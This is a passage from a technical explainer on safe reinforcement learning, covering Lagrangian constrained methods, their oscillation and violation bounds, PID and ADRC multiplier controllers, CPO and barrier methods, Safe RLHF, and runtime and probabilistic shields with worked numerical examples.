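| Learned reset or recovery | nothing for *Leave No Trace*, recorded violations for *Recovery RL* | a person to step in if the learned policy fails |
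| Mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | a competent mentor and a measure of similarity between situations | immediate answers |

SAILR's requirement for its backup is the easiest to test. If the backup completes 299 independent test episodes from the starting state without an accident, a designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. The tests are risky if the backup is bad, and they don't validate the risk estimates that the gate uses in other states. The same tests could check the average cost of SOOPER's backup from the start, but only in the environment where they take place. They can't show that SOOPER's backup is at least as cautious as the best safe policy in every state, because there are states it never reaches in testing.

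## How do Lagrangian methods enforce a constraint, and what do they promise during training?

A Lagrangian method lets the learner act at every step and penalizes it afterwards for the cost it incurs, whereas a gate decides before each step whether the learner may act. The penalty per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises only after the learner has exceeded its cost limit, so in the basic version of the method nothing restrains the learner until then.

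### From a budget to a price

The starting point is the usual constrained problem: maximise the expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ while keeping the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below $d$. The Lagrangian merges the two into one formula, where $\lambda$ now stands for the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which makes $L$ equal to the reward. The policy with the highest $L$ against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward while staying within budget.

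For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the learner only has to maximise the total of $r-\lambda c$. Any unconstrained learner can do that. The algorithm alternates between the two players:

1. Run the current policy for a round of episodes and estimate its expected cost.
2. Change the multiplier to $\max\{0,\ \lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)\}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Improve the policy a little on $r-\lambda c$ at the new price, and start again.

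*CSPO* (2026) calls this the standard scheme for constrained problems and traces PPO-Lagrangian, the version that Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym, back to it. PPO judges an action by its advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. PPO-Lagrangian also estimates a cost advantage $A_c$ and combines it with the reward advantage $A_r$:

$$A=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$

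The division keeps a high price from producing huge updates.

This example uses a budget of 25, a step size of 0.05 and a multiplier that starts at 0. The last column is for a shortcut through a hazard, with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.

| Round | Average cost | Cost minus budget | New multiplier | Shortcut's combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 1.75 | 0.09 |
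| 2 | 45 | +20 | 2.75 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 3.00 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 2.75 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | −15 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The agent exceeds its cost budget in the first three rounds. After round 1, the Lagrange multiplier is still too low to make the shortcut unattractive. The multiplier peaks when the cost is almost back within budget. After round 4 it is 2.75, the same as after round 2, although the cost has fallen from 45 to 20. The agent therefore becomes more cautious than it needs to be, and by round 5 it is leaving 15 units of the budget unused. If it stays under budget, the multiplier will fall until the shortcut is worth taking again.

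The delay comes from the update rule. As long as the multiplier does not hit zero, it equals the step size times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget, here $0.05\times(35+20+5-5-15)=2$. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that it explains why the multiplier typically trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle in training curves. They add that the convergence proofs of the time required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows training to pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

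### Why the right price exists

The algorithm is useful only if some value of the Lagrange multiplier leads to the best safe policy. Many optimisation problems have no such value, and constrained reinforcement learning looks likely to be one of them because reward and cost are not convex in the policy.

Suppose an agent can follow a reckless policy (reward 100, cost 60) or a careful one (reward 40, cost 10), and can choose between them at random at the start of each episode. If average cost must stay within a limit of $d=25$, the agent does best by being reckless in 30% of episodes, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 58. The reckless policy brings 60 more reward and 50 more cost, so with a multiplier of $\lambda=60/50=1.2$, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is 28 for both policies. Adding back $\lambda d=30$ gives a Lagrangian value of 58. No other multiplier gives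 the Lagrangian a lower maximum, so its lowest maximum equals the best reward the agent can earn within the limit.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these times, and any weighted average of two policies' times can be produced by a single policy. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which makes the duality gap zero.

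Paternain and colleagues note that the theorem does not give a way to solve the problem, because finding the right Lagrange multiplier means solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate value. Neural network policies add an approximation error. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in a policy's action probabilities can grow to an error of 1 in the distribution of states and actions it visits, on a scale where 2 means the true and approximate distributions don't overlap.

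Planning for the worst-case environment can also reopen the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval and the policy must meet the constraint in the worst case. The gap in this example is positive unless the interval shrinks to a point. A designer therefore can't add a gate's worst-case reasoning to a Lagrangian method and assume that strong duality still holds.

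The learner may behave unsafely even with the right Lagrange multiplier. When the multiplier is 1.2, the reckless policy, the careful policy and every mixture of them score the same, so a learner that always picks the reckless policy is optimal, yet it incurs a cost of 60 in every episode.

### Safe episodes that pay for unsafe ones

Suppose this learner picks the better policy at the current Lagrange multiplier, which is updated with a step size of 0.05. Below 1.2, the learner picks the reckless policy and the multiplier rises by 1.75, and above 1.2, it picks the careful policy and the multiplier falls by 0.75. The learner soon enters a ten-round cycle that repeats forever, with three reckless rounds and an average cost of exactly 25.

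Two ways of adding up violations give opposite verdicts on this agent:

$$V_{\text{weak}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_c(\pi_n)-d\big),\qquad V_{\text{strong}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\{0,\ J_c(\pi_n)-d\}.$$

The weak total can't exceed the final multiplier divided by the step size, because the multiplier adds up the same differences. In the example, the multiplier never exceeds 2.75, so the weak total never exceeds 55, however long training lasts. The strong total grows by 105 every cycle and passes 10,000 within 1,000 rounds.

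Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed four learning algorithms for small environments. For all four, regret and violation grow roughly with $\sqrt N$. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, the bound applies only to the weak total, in which careful episodes can cancel unsafe ones. The other two algorithms solve a linear program in each episode, with the amount of time spent on each state and action as variables, and their bound covers the strong total. The paper left open whether a Lagrangian method could match that bound.

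The usual remedy is to output a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random for each episode. Its expected cost is within budget, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the guarantee covers the random choice, not the policy the agent runs. For example, a mixture over the ten-round cycle has a cost of 60 in 30% of episodes.

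### Bounds without cancellation

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an early answer to Efroni and colleagues, bounded the strong total but had to solve a computationally intensive planning problem in every episode. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) then bounded the same total with an efficient alternating scheme. The scheme rewards the policy for randomness (entropy) and shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update.

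If the two-policy agent receives a bonus of 10 times the entropy of its choice, it no longer switches abruptly between policies at a multiplier of 1.2. At a multiplier of 1.37, it is reckless in exactly 30% of episodes, so there is now a multiplier at which the learner itself meets the budget. The shrinking damps the swings around that value.

The proven bound on the strong total is weak, however. It grows with $N^{0.93}$, so halving the bound on the average violation takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. The method did better in simulation. In a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the plain algorithm kept breaking the constraint throughout the run, while the new one's oscillations died down. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for this test because the theorem's settings would have needed far more episodes to show a benefit.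 They also found that changing the learning rate affects how fast the plain algorithm oscillates but not how far.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth to $\sqrt N$ with a multiplier that takes only two values. It is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the policy within budget, and otherwise $(H+1)/\rho$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraint. For 100 steps and a margin of 5, the higher value is 20.2. Because the algorithm sets the multiplier after the policy is chosen, it penalizes each unit over budget by 20.2 but doesn't reward units under it, so a careful episode can't offset a reckless one. But the designer has to know $\rho$ in advance.

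Other work focuses on the final policy. In Müller and colleagues' theory, halving the final policy's error takes about 1,000 times as many updates. Lu and colleagues reduce this to about 11 times. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, the returned policy does not violate the constraint at all, though the policies that collect the data may violate it.

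None of these results makes every training episode safe. If the strong total were at most $10\sqrt N$, then 10,000 episodes could contain 1,000 units of excess cost, enough for 28 episodes as bad as the reckless policy. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its cumulative bounds do not imply safety in each episode. A better proof wouldn't help because, as Müller and colleagues explain, an agent that knows neither the costs nor the dynamics has to try an action at least once to find out that it is unsafe. The algorithms of Efroni and Stradi even tend towards unfamiliar actions, because they judge a policy by the lowest cost consistent with the data, whereas MASE uses the highest.

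### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues kept the alternating scheme and changed how the multiplier reacts. They borrowed the PID controller from engineering, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With $e_n=J_c(\pi_n)-d$,

$$\lambda_{n+1}=\max\Big\{0,\ K_P\,e_n+K_I\sum_{i\le n}e_i+K_D\,(e_n-e_{n-1})\Big\}.$$

The middle term is the plain method's multiplier. The proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears with it, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget. With $K_P=K_I=0.05$ and $K_D=0$, the costs in the trace would give multipliers of 3.5, 3.75, 3.25, 2.5 and 1.25. The multiplier is twice as high after the first round and falls faster once the cost is below the budget, so in a real run the costs would also have come down sooner. On a button-pressing task with the four-legged Doggo robot, the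 plain method oscillated throughout training, while the PID version damped the swings and largely kept within the limit.

PID control can't stop the cycle in the two-policy example, because no value of the multiplier makes that learner mix the two policies. It helps learners that change their policy gradually, but it needs well-chosen gains. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of gains on a task with several constraints and found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow part of that range.

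*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). An observer estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than the multiplier, such as noise or the learner's own progress, and the controller adjusts the multiplier to compensate. The controller also steers the cost towards a target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to the budget. The table gives the percentage of training during which the agent was over budget on two simulated tasks, pushing a box with the Car robot and driving a racing car to a goal.

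| Learner and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, box | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, racing car | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, box | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, racing car | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| TD3, box | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, racing car | 75 | 73 | 71 |

The improvement is large in most rows, but the best agent in the table still spent more than a quarter of its training over budget. This is partly deliberate, because the controller's target starts above the budget and falls gradually. If the cost starts at 60 and is steady, a tightening speed of 0.1 puts the target at about 51 at time 10, 32 at time 30 and 26 at time 50, so it stays above a budget of 25 throughout. On a simulated swimming robot, the final policies also violated the constraint, at rates of 12–14% with ADRC and 28–38% with PID.

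The method only partly spares designers the tuning it was meant to remove. Lowering one of the remaining gains from 1 to 0.01 reduced the share of training spent over budget on the racing car task from 70% to 20%. Every setting did better than PID, which was over budget for 79% of training.

A separate problem arises if the constraint has to hold in every state. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and a neural network has to supply them. A plain update makes such a network unstable, because raising the price in one dangerous state also raises it in safe states nearby. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train the network to match a calculated target:

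$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}.$$

Here $F(s)$ measures future violations from state $s$ and is zero or less if there are none, and $\rho$ is now the weight of an added penalty on the square of the violation. If the multiplier in a state is 1, $\rho$ is 2 and $F$ is 0.5, the effective multiplier is 2 immediately, before the multiplier itself has risen. The paper reports less oscillation, better safety and higher reward than earlier methods. Its theorem applies to the limit of training and does not bound violations along the way. If $F$ is a count of future violations, the paper's standard example, it can never be negative, so the target multiplier in a state can never decrease.

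Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply the same kind of penalty to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps, so it can represent several good actions at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The Lagrangian guides this refinement, so an erratic multiplier makes the guidance erratic. With the squared penalty, the effective multiplier for an action with predicted cost $Q_c$ becomes $\lambda+\rho(Q_c-d)$, or zero if that is negative. For $\lambda=2$, $\rho=0.1$ and a budget of $d=25$, the effective multiplier is 3.5 for an action with a predicted cost of 40 and 1 for an action with a predicted cost of 15. The term $\rho(Q_c-d)$ works like the proportional term in PID, except that it uses each action's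 predicted cost instead of the average cost of a round.

Cheng and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier methods at competitive reward. They also state that the penalty leaves the best policy's distribution of actions unchanged, but their equation for this holds only for actions whose predicted cost equals the budget. The steering also depends on accurate cost predictions, and they describe the predictions as inaccurate early in training.

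The multiplier can also jump when an algorithm solves for it exactly. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact solution is always zero or the highest value allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a multiplier that responds gradually. Their agents met the budget for average cost in all six test settings.

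### Predicting the cost of an update

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, does not wait for a violation. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use data from the current policy $\pi_n$ to predict the cost of a candidate $\pi$, and accept only candidates with

$$J_c(\pi_n)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d.$$

The expectation is over states from the current policy and actions from the candidate. Among the candidates that pass, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward, while a trust region of size $\Delta$ limits how much the policy can change, as in TRPO. The prediction is accurate for small changes but does not account for the different states the new policy will visit.

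Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. After an update, the expected cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{n+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, the permitted excess is 140. With costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing. Limiting the excess to 1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller.

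A stricter version subtracts an allowance for this error and keeps every policy within budget if the first policy is safe and the advantages are exact. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because its steps would be too small. If the first policy has a cost of 60, as in the trace, no small update can bring it down to 25, so CPO can only take steps that reduce cost. CPO also doesn't bound the uncertainty in its estimates, which come from a limited number of episodes. Stooke and colleagues add that the simpler Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' original Safety Gym comparison.

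### Keeping every policy within budget

Some relatives of these methods do keep every policy safe during training. One is the barrier method, which replaces the multiplier with a term that grows steep near the budget. The learner maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\ln\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The effective multiplier on cost is $\eta/(d-J_c)$. With $\eta=5$ and a budget of $d=25$, it is 0.33 at a cost of 10, 1 at a cost of 20, and 50 at a cost of 24.9. The multiplier therefore rises before the agent reaches its budget, whereas in the trace it rose afterwards. With small enough steps and reliable cost estimates, the agent never exceeds the budget.

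This leaves a permanent gap between the agent's cost and the budget, which lowers its reward. In the two-policy example, the agent would settle at a cost of about 20.8 and a reward of 53 instead of 58. A smaller $\eta$ narrows the gap but leaves less room for error. The logarithm is also undefined when the cost is at or above the budget, so training has to begin with a safe policy. Stooke and colleagues saw this as a problem for agents that start with random policies or have noisy cost estimates.

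Linear programming can achieve the same in small environments if, as in ActSafe, the agent runs only policies whose highest plausible cost is within budget and starts from one it already knows is safe. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu, Zhou and colleagues showed that if the designer knows a starting policy that is safe with some margin, the agent can avoid all violations with high probability, and its regret still grows only with $\sqrt N$. If such a policy exists but nobody knows it, their Lagrangian method, which uses a pessimistic multiplier update, keeps the total violation bounded but not at zero.

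*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts without a safe policy, and the agent can violate constraints during an opening phase while it estimates its environment. Every policy it runs after that is safe with high probability. The theoretical length of the opening phase grows with the fourth power of the episode length and the square of the number of states, so it would be very long for a robot.

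The safe policy can also come from a simulator. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train an agent on many simulated versions of a task, where violations harm nobody. The agent learns a set of good policies for different versions and one policy that is safe in all of them. In the real environment, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others. The safety guarantee depends on the real task resembling the simulated ones and on one policy being safe by a margin in every version.

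Mixing again works because the constraint is on expected cost. If the safe policy costs 10 and an untested one could cost as much as 100, using the untested one in a sixth of episodes keeps the expected cost within the budget of 25. Every policy the agent runs is formally safe, although one episode in six may cost four times the budget. Efroni and colleagues had a different objection to cautious methods that build up unused budget with a known policy before they explore. They considered these methods too conservative to perform well in practice.

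Methods that keep every policy safe also differ in how much data they need. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, methods that learn a model of the environment need more samples in larger environments. To halve the final error, they say, these methods need about four times as many samples, while their own earlier method, which doesn't need a model, needs about 64 times as many.

### Multipliers in language model training

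Developers also use multipliers to train language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), human raters judged the two separately, so they did not have to weigh a helpful but dangerous answer against a harmless refusal. One model learned to predict helpfulness from these judgements and another learned to predict harm, and a multiplier set the balance between them while the language model trained. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2%. The constraint again applied to an average, in this case over prompts, so the language model could satisfy it and still give a few very harmful answers.

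Violations during training matter less here than for a robot, because the answers normally go to a scoring model, not a user. Later work has therefore focused on the finished model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train a model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit. They then test it on held-out data and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the limit. Training and testing use the same kind of score, so the test result is only as trustworthy as the model that predicts harm.

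## How do runtime shields work, and what must be known to build one?

A runtime shield relies on a model of the dangers that someone writes before training. A Lagrangian method instead learns about a danger by incurring its cost, and an uncertainty gate learns about it from the measured costs of similar actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought shielding into reinforcement learning from formal methods, a field in which engineers prove mathematically that a system obeys a given rule.

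### A rule, a model and a game

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this by trial and error. The designer does know the safety rules. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

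Building a shield for the tank takes four steps, all before training.

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". A program converts it into an automaton, which keeps track of whatever the rule depends on, such as the seconds since the last switch.
2. The designer writes an abstract model of the environment. For the tank, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 while the valve is open and 0 while it is closed. The model leaves out energy use because the rule doesn't depend on it.
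3. An algorithm treats the result as a game. The agent chooses the valve position, and an opponent chooses the flows within the stated ranges. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule for ever, whatever the opponent does.
4. In each of these safe states, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another safe state.

The algorithm in step 3 works backwards from the set of states that break the rule, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains. It adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the opponent can respond in a way that leads into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The computing time is proportional to the size of the model.

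The tank is simple enough to solve by hand. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by up to 6 litres. The shield therefore permits opening it only below 94 litres. After the valve closes, the level can fall by up to 3 litres, so the shield permits closing it only above 3 litres. A check only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the agent was allowed to close it.

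### Why the first training step is as safe as the last

Every safe state has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a safe state. If training starts in a safe state, the agent therefore never leaves the safe states. This argument doesn't depend on the learner, so it covers the random actions at the start of training as well as the final policy. It also uses no data, so unlucky measurements can't cause a failure.

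Like a gate, a shield can filter out unsafe actions before the learner chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. Both methods give the same protection. Filtering is easy with learners that accept a list of forbidden actions, as some versions of PPO do. Correcting works with any learner, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that overwriting the learner's choices can slow exploration. They suggest substituting a similar action, or the learner's second choice if it ranks its options.

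The environment and shield together form a single Markov decision process that doesn't change during training, so an algorithm that converges on such processes still converges with the shield in place. MASE doesn't give the learner a fixed process, because its gate changes with every new batch of data.

This holds only if the model covers everything the real environment can do. Suppose the inlet can actually deliver 2.5 litres per second. The shield will let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the water can reach 100.5 litres and overflow the tank. The shield doesn't learn from this, so it will allow the same action next time.

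A cautious designer can widen the ranges in the model. Allowing for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, for example, lowers the opening threshold from 94 litres to 91. But if the model is too pessimistic, no shield exists. If the inflow through an open valve might be only 0.5 litres per second, the outflow could drain the tank even with the valve open, so the agent has no way to win the game. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement.

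### Small risks that add up

Often the agent can't rule out harm completely. A delivery drone may collide with another aircraft that flies erratically, however carefully it flies itself. A probabilistic shield therefore uses a model with probabilities and limits the risk. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$, which the agent achieves by following the safest possible policy. The risk of an action is then

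$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Early probabilistic shields blocked an action if its risk exceeded a threshold.

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes four decisions in a row, each between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The dangerous action has a risk of 0.1 each time, because the agent could choose the safe action at every later decision, so a threshold of 0.1 always permits it. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

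### Carrying the allowance from step to step

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the overall limit $p$. In a state with allowance $m$, it chooses two things: a probability $x_a$ for each action $a$, and an allowance $m'(s')$ for each state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

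$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m'(s')\le m\quad\text{and}\quad m'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'.$$

The average of the next allowances must not exceed the current one, and no state may receive an allowance below its unavoidable risk $\beta$. An unsafe state has $\beta=1$, so its allowance is always 1.

Suppose a rover has an allowance of 0.05 and must get down a hill. The steep path has a risk of 0.06, the gentle path has a risk of 0.03, and there is no danger at the bottom. If the rover takes the steep path with probability $x$, the condition becomes

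$$0.06x+0.03(1-x)\le 0.05,$$

so $x$ can be at most two thirds. A threshold of 0.05 on each action would rule out the steep path entirely. If the steep path earns a reward of 10 and the gentle path 4, the mixture earns 8 on average and the threshold only 4.

The rover can also save some of its allowance. If it takes the gentle path with probability 1, it fails with probability 0.03. If it doesn't fail, it can keep an allowance of about 0.021 for later, because $0.03+0.97\times0.021$ is about 0.05. In the example with four decisions, taking the dangerous action once uses up the whole allowance of 0.1, so the agent must choose the safe action after that.

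The safety theorem is that every policy the shield accepts reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$. To prove it, let $F_n(s,m)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps from a safe state $s$ with allowance $m$:

1. For $n=0$ this probability is zero, so it is at most $m$.
2. Suppose that it is at most $m$ for some $n$, in every safe state and for every allowance.
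3. The probability for $n+1$ steps is the average of the probabilities in the next states, where an unsafe state counts as 1. Each of these is at most the allowance of that state.
4. The average of the next allowances is at most $m$, so the probability for $n+1$ steps is also at most $m$.

The theorem bounds the risk of each episode separately, starting with the first training episode. With $p=0.05$, an agent could still fail in about 50 of its first 1,000 episodes.

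By the optimality theorem, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit, provided that $\beta$ is exact. Any policy that meets the limit can pass the shield by assigning each next state exactly the risk that the policy will run from there. If the computed $\beta$ is slightly too high, the shield is slightly too strict. The resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero with the error, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

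Underestimating $\beta$ would break the safety theorem. The usual way to compute $\beta$ starts from zero and approaches it from below, so stopping early would give an underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also gives an upper bound. Their pseudo-code defines $\beta$ with a maximum over policies, but the text correctly uses a minimum. Code that followed the pseudo-code would compute the risk of the riskiest policy and block nearly everything.

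The shield was tested with PPO on grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pacman, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The agents met the limit throughout training. The safety model for Pacman includes the ghost but leaves out the coins, and still has more than 100,000 states. Learning took noticeably longer where the direct route to the goal crossed lava, because the agent had to find a detour.

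### Building a shield with current tools

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle models with up to billions of states, but using them has required expertise that few reinforcement learning researchers have. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that builds shields and attaches them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It can then limit the actions available to the learner or correct the learner's choices.

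Writing the model is now the main task left to the user. For grid worlds, a companion library called MiniGridSafe generates the model automatically and can include slippery tiles and hostile opponents. For other environments, the user must write the model in PRISM, a specialised modelling language. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. A robot with six sensor readings, each divided into 100 levels, has a trillion states.

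TempestPy applies its threshold to each action separately, so the total risk over many actions can exceed the threshold. If no action meets the threshold, TempestPy permits the least risky ones. In a test on a slippery cliff with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents still fell into the lava a few times, though far less often than an unshielded agent. In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid on a fixed route. The threshold was zero, so there was no permitted risk to add up, and the agent learned to reach the goal while consistently avoiding capture.

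### Training a learner that expects to be corrected

If a guard corrects the learner's actions, the learner should account for this when it estimates how good a state is. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this for an agent that learns partly from recorded data. It assumes access to a fixed rule that classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The guard replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and the learner values each state only by the safe actions available there.

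The theorem shows only that these value estimates converge. From the first step onwards, the agent's safety depends on the rule, and the theorem would hold equally well for an unsafe rule, such as one that let the agent open the tank's valve at 97 litres.

The experiments used Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play per game. Removing the guard lowered the score in all six games of one comparison, for example from about 125,000 to 102,000 in *Crazy Climber*. When Cai and colleagues kept the guard but let the learner's estimates include unsafe actions, the scores in *Breakout* and *Qbert* were lower than without a guard. So a guard can hurt performance if the learner trains as though it weren't there.

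In *Seaquest*, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. A complete and correct rule would have prevented all violations, so the supplied rule apparently missed some dangers.

### Learning the risk instead of modelling it

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with a backup policy that the agent trains alongside its task policy. The backup learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. At step $h$, the task policy may act if the risk of taking its action and then following the backup is below an allowance $\epsilon_h$. Otherwise the backup acts. The allowances add up to at most the overall limit $\epsilon$. Recovery RL instead estimates an action's risk from how the agent as a whole currently behaves, so it may block an action from which a good backup could still recover.

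RECREG gives a rejected action a value of zero. Rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest value an action can have, and the learner gains nothing by proposing the rejected action again.

The guarantee depends on what the designer knows. If the designer has a complete model of how the environment behaves, RECREG can compute the risks exactly and protect the agent from the first step. Otherwise, the agent can estimate the model from its own experience. The guarantee then starts only after the agent has tried every action in every state about

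$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2|S|\,\ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, ignoring a constant. Here $H$ is the number of steps within which a danger must show itself, $\epsilon'$ the required accuracy, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions. With 400 states, four actions, $H=10$, $\epsilon'=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 4 billion tries for each action in each state, including the dangerous ones. In a third version, the agent learns the risks directly without a model, and the proof covers only the limit of training.

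Even with a complete model, the safety theorem has a gap. It requires the backup's risk from the start to be below $\epsilon$ and the step allowances to add up to at most $\epsilon$, but an agent can incur both risks in one episode. Take $\epsilon=0.1$ and an episode of ten steps, with an allowance of 0.01 for each. Suppose the first step has a risk of 0.09 whatever the agent does. The backup takes that step, and on each of the other nine the shield permits an action with a risk just below 0.01. The agent's probability of failure is then almost $1-0.91\times0.99^9$, or about 0.17. To close the gap, the sum of the backup's initial risk and the step allowances would have to be at most $\epsilon$.

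Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with the risk-allowance shield on four small tasks, giving both a complete model. RECREG earned more reward on all four, for instance 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. The risk-allowance shield permits better policies in theory, but they are harder to find because its learner has to choose an allowance for every possible next state. On the data-streaming task, RECREG stayed safe in 95.1% of episodes, below the 96% target but within the reported margin of error. The main comparison with other methods uses the last 100 training episodes, so it does not measure safety early in training.

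*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the risk-allowance idea to costs and needs no model. It trains a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can still achieve after each action. The state includes the remaining budget for expected cost. If the predicted cost of the learner's mixture of actions exceeds this budget, the shield mixes in the most cautious action. Suppose the remaining budget is 25, and the predicted costs are 30 for the learner's mixture and 10 for the cautious action. Without discounting, the agent then takes the cautious action a quarter of the time, since $0.75\times30+0.25\times10=25$.

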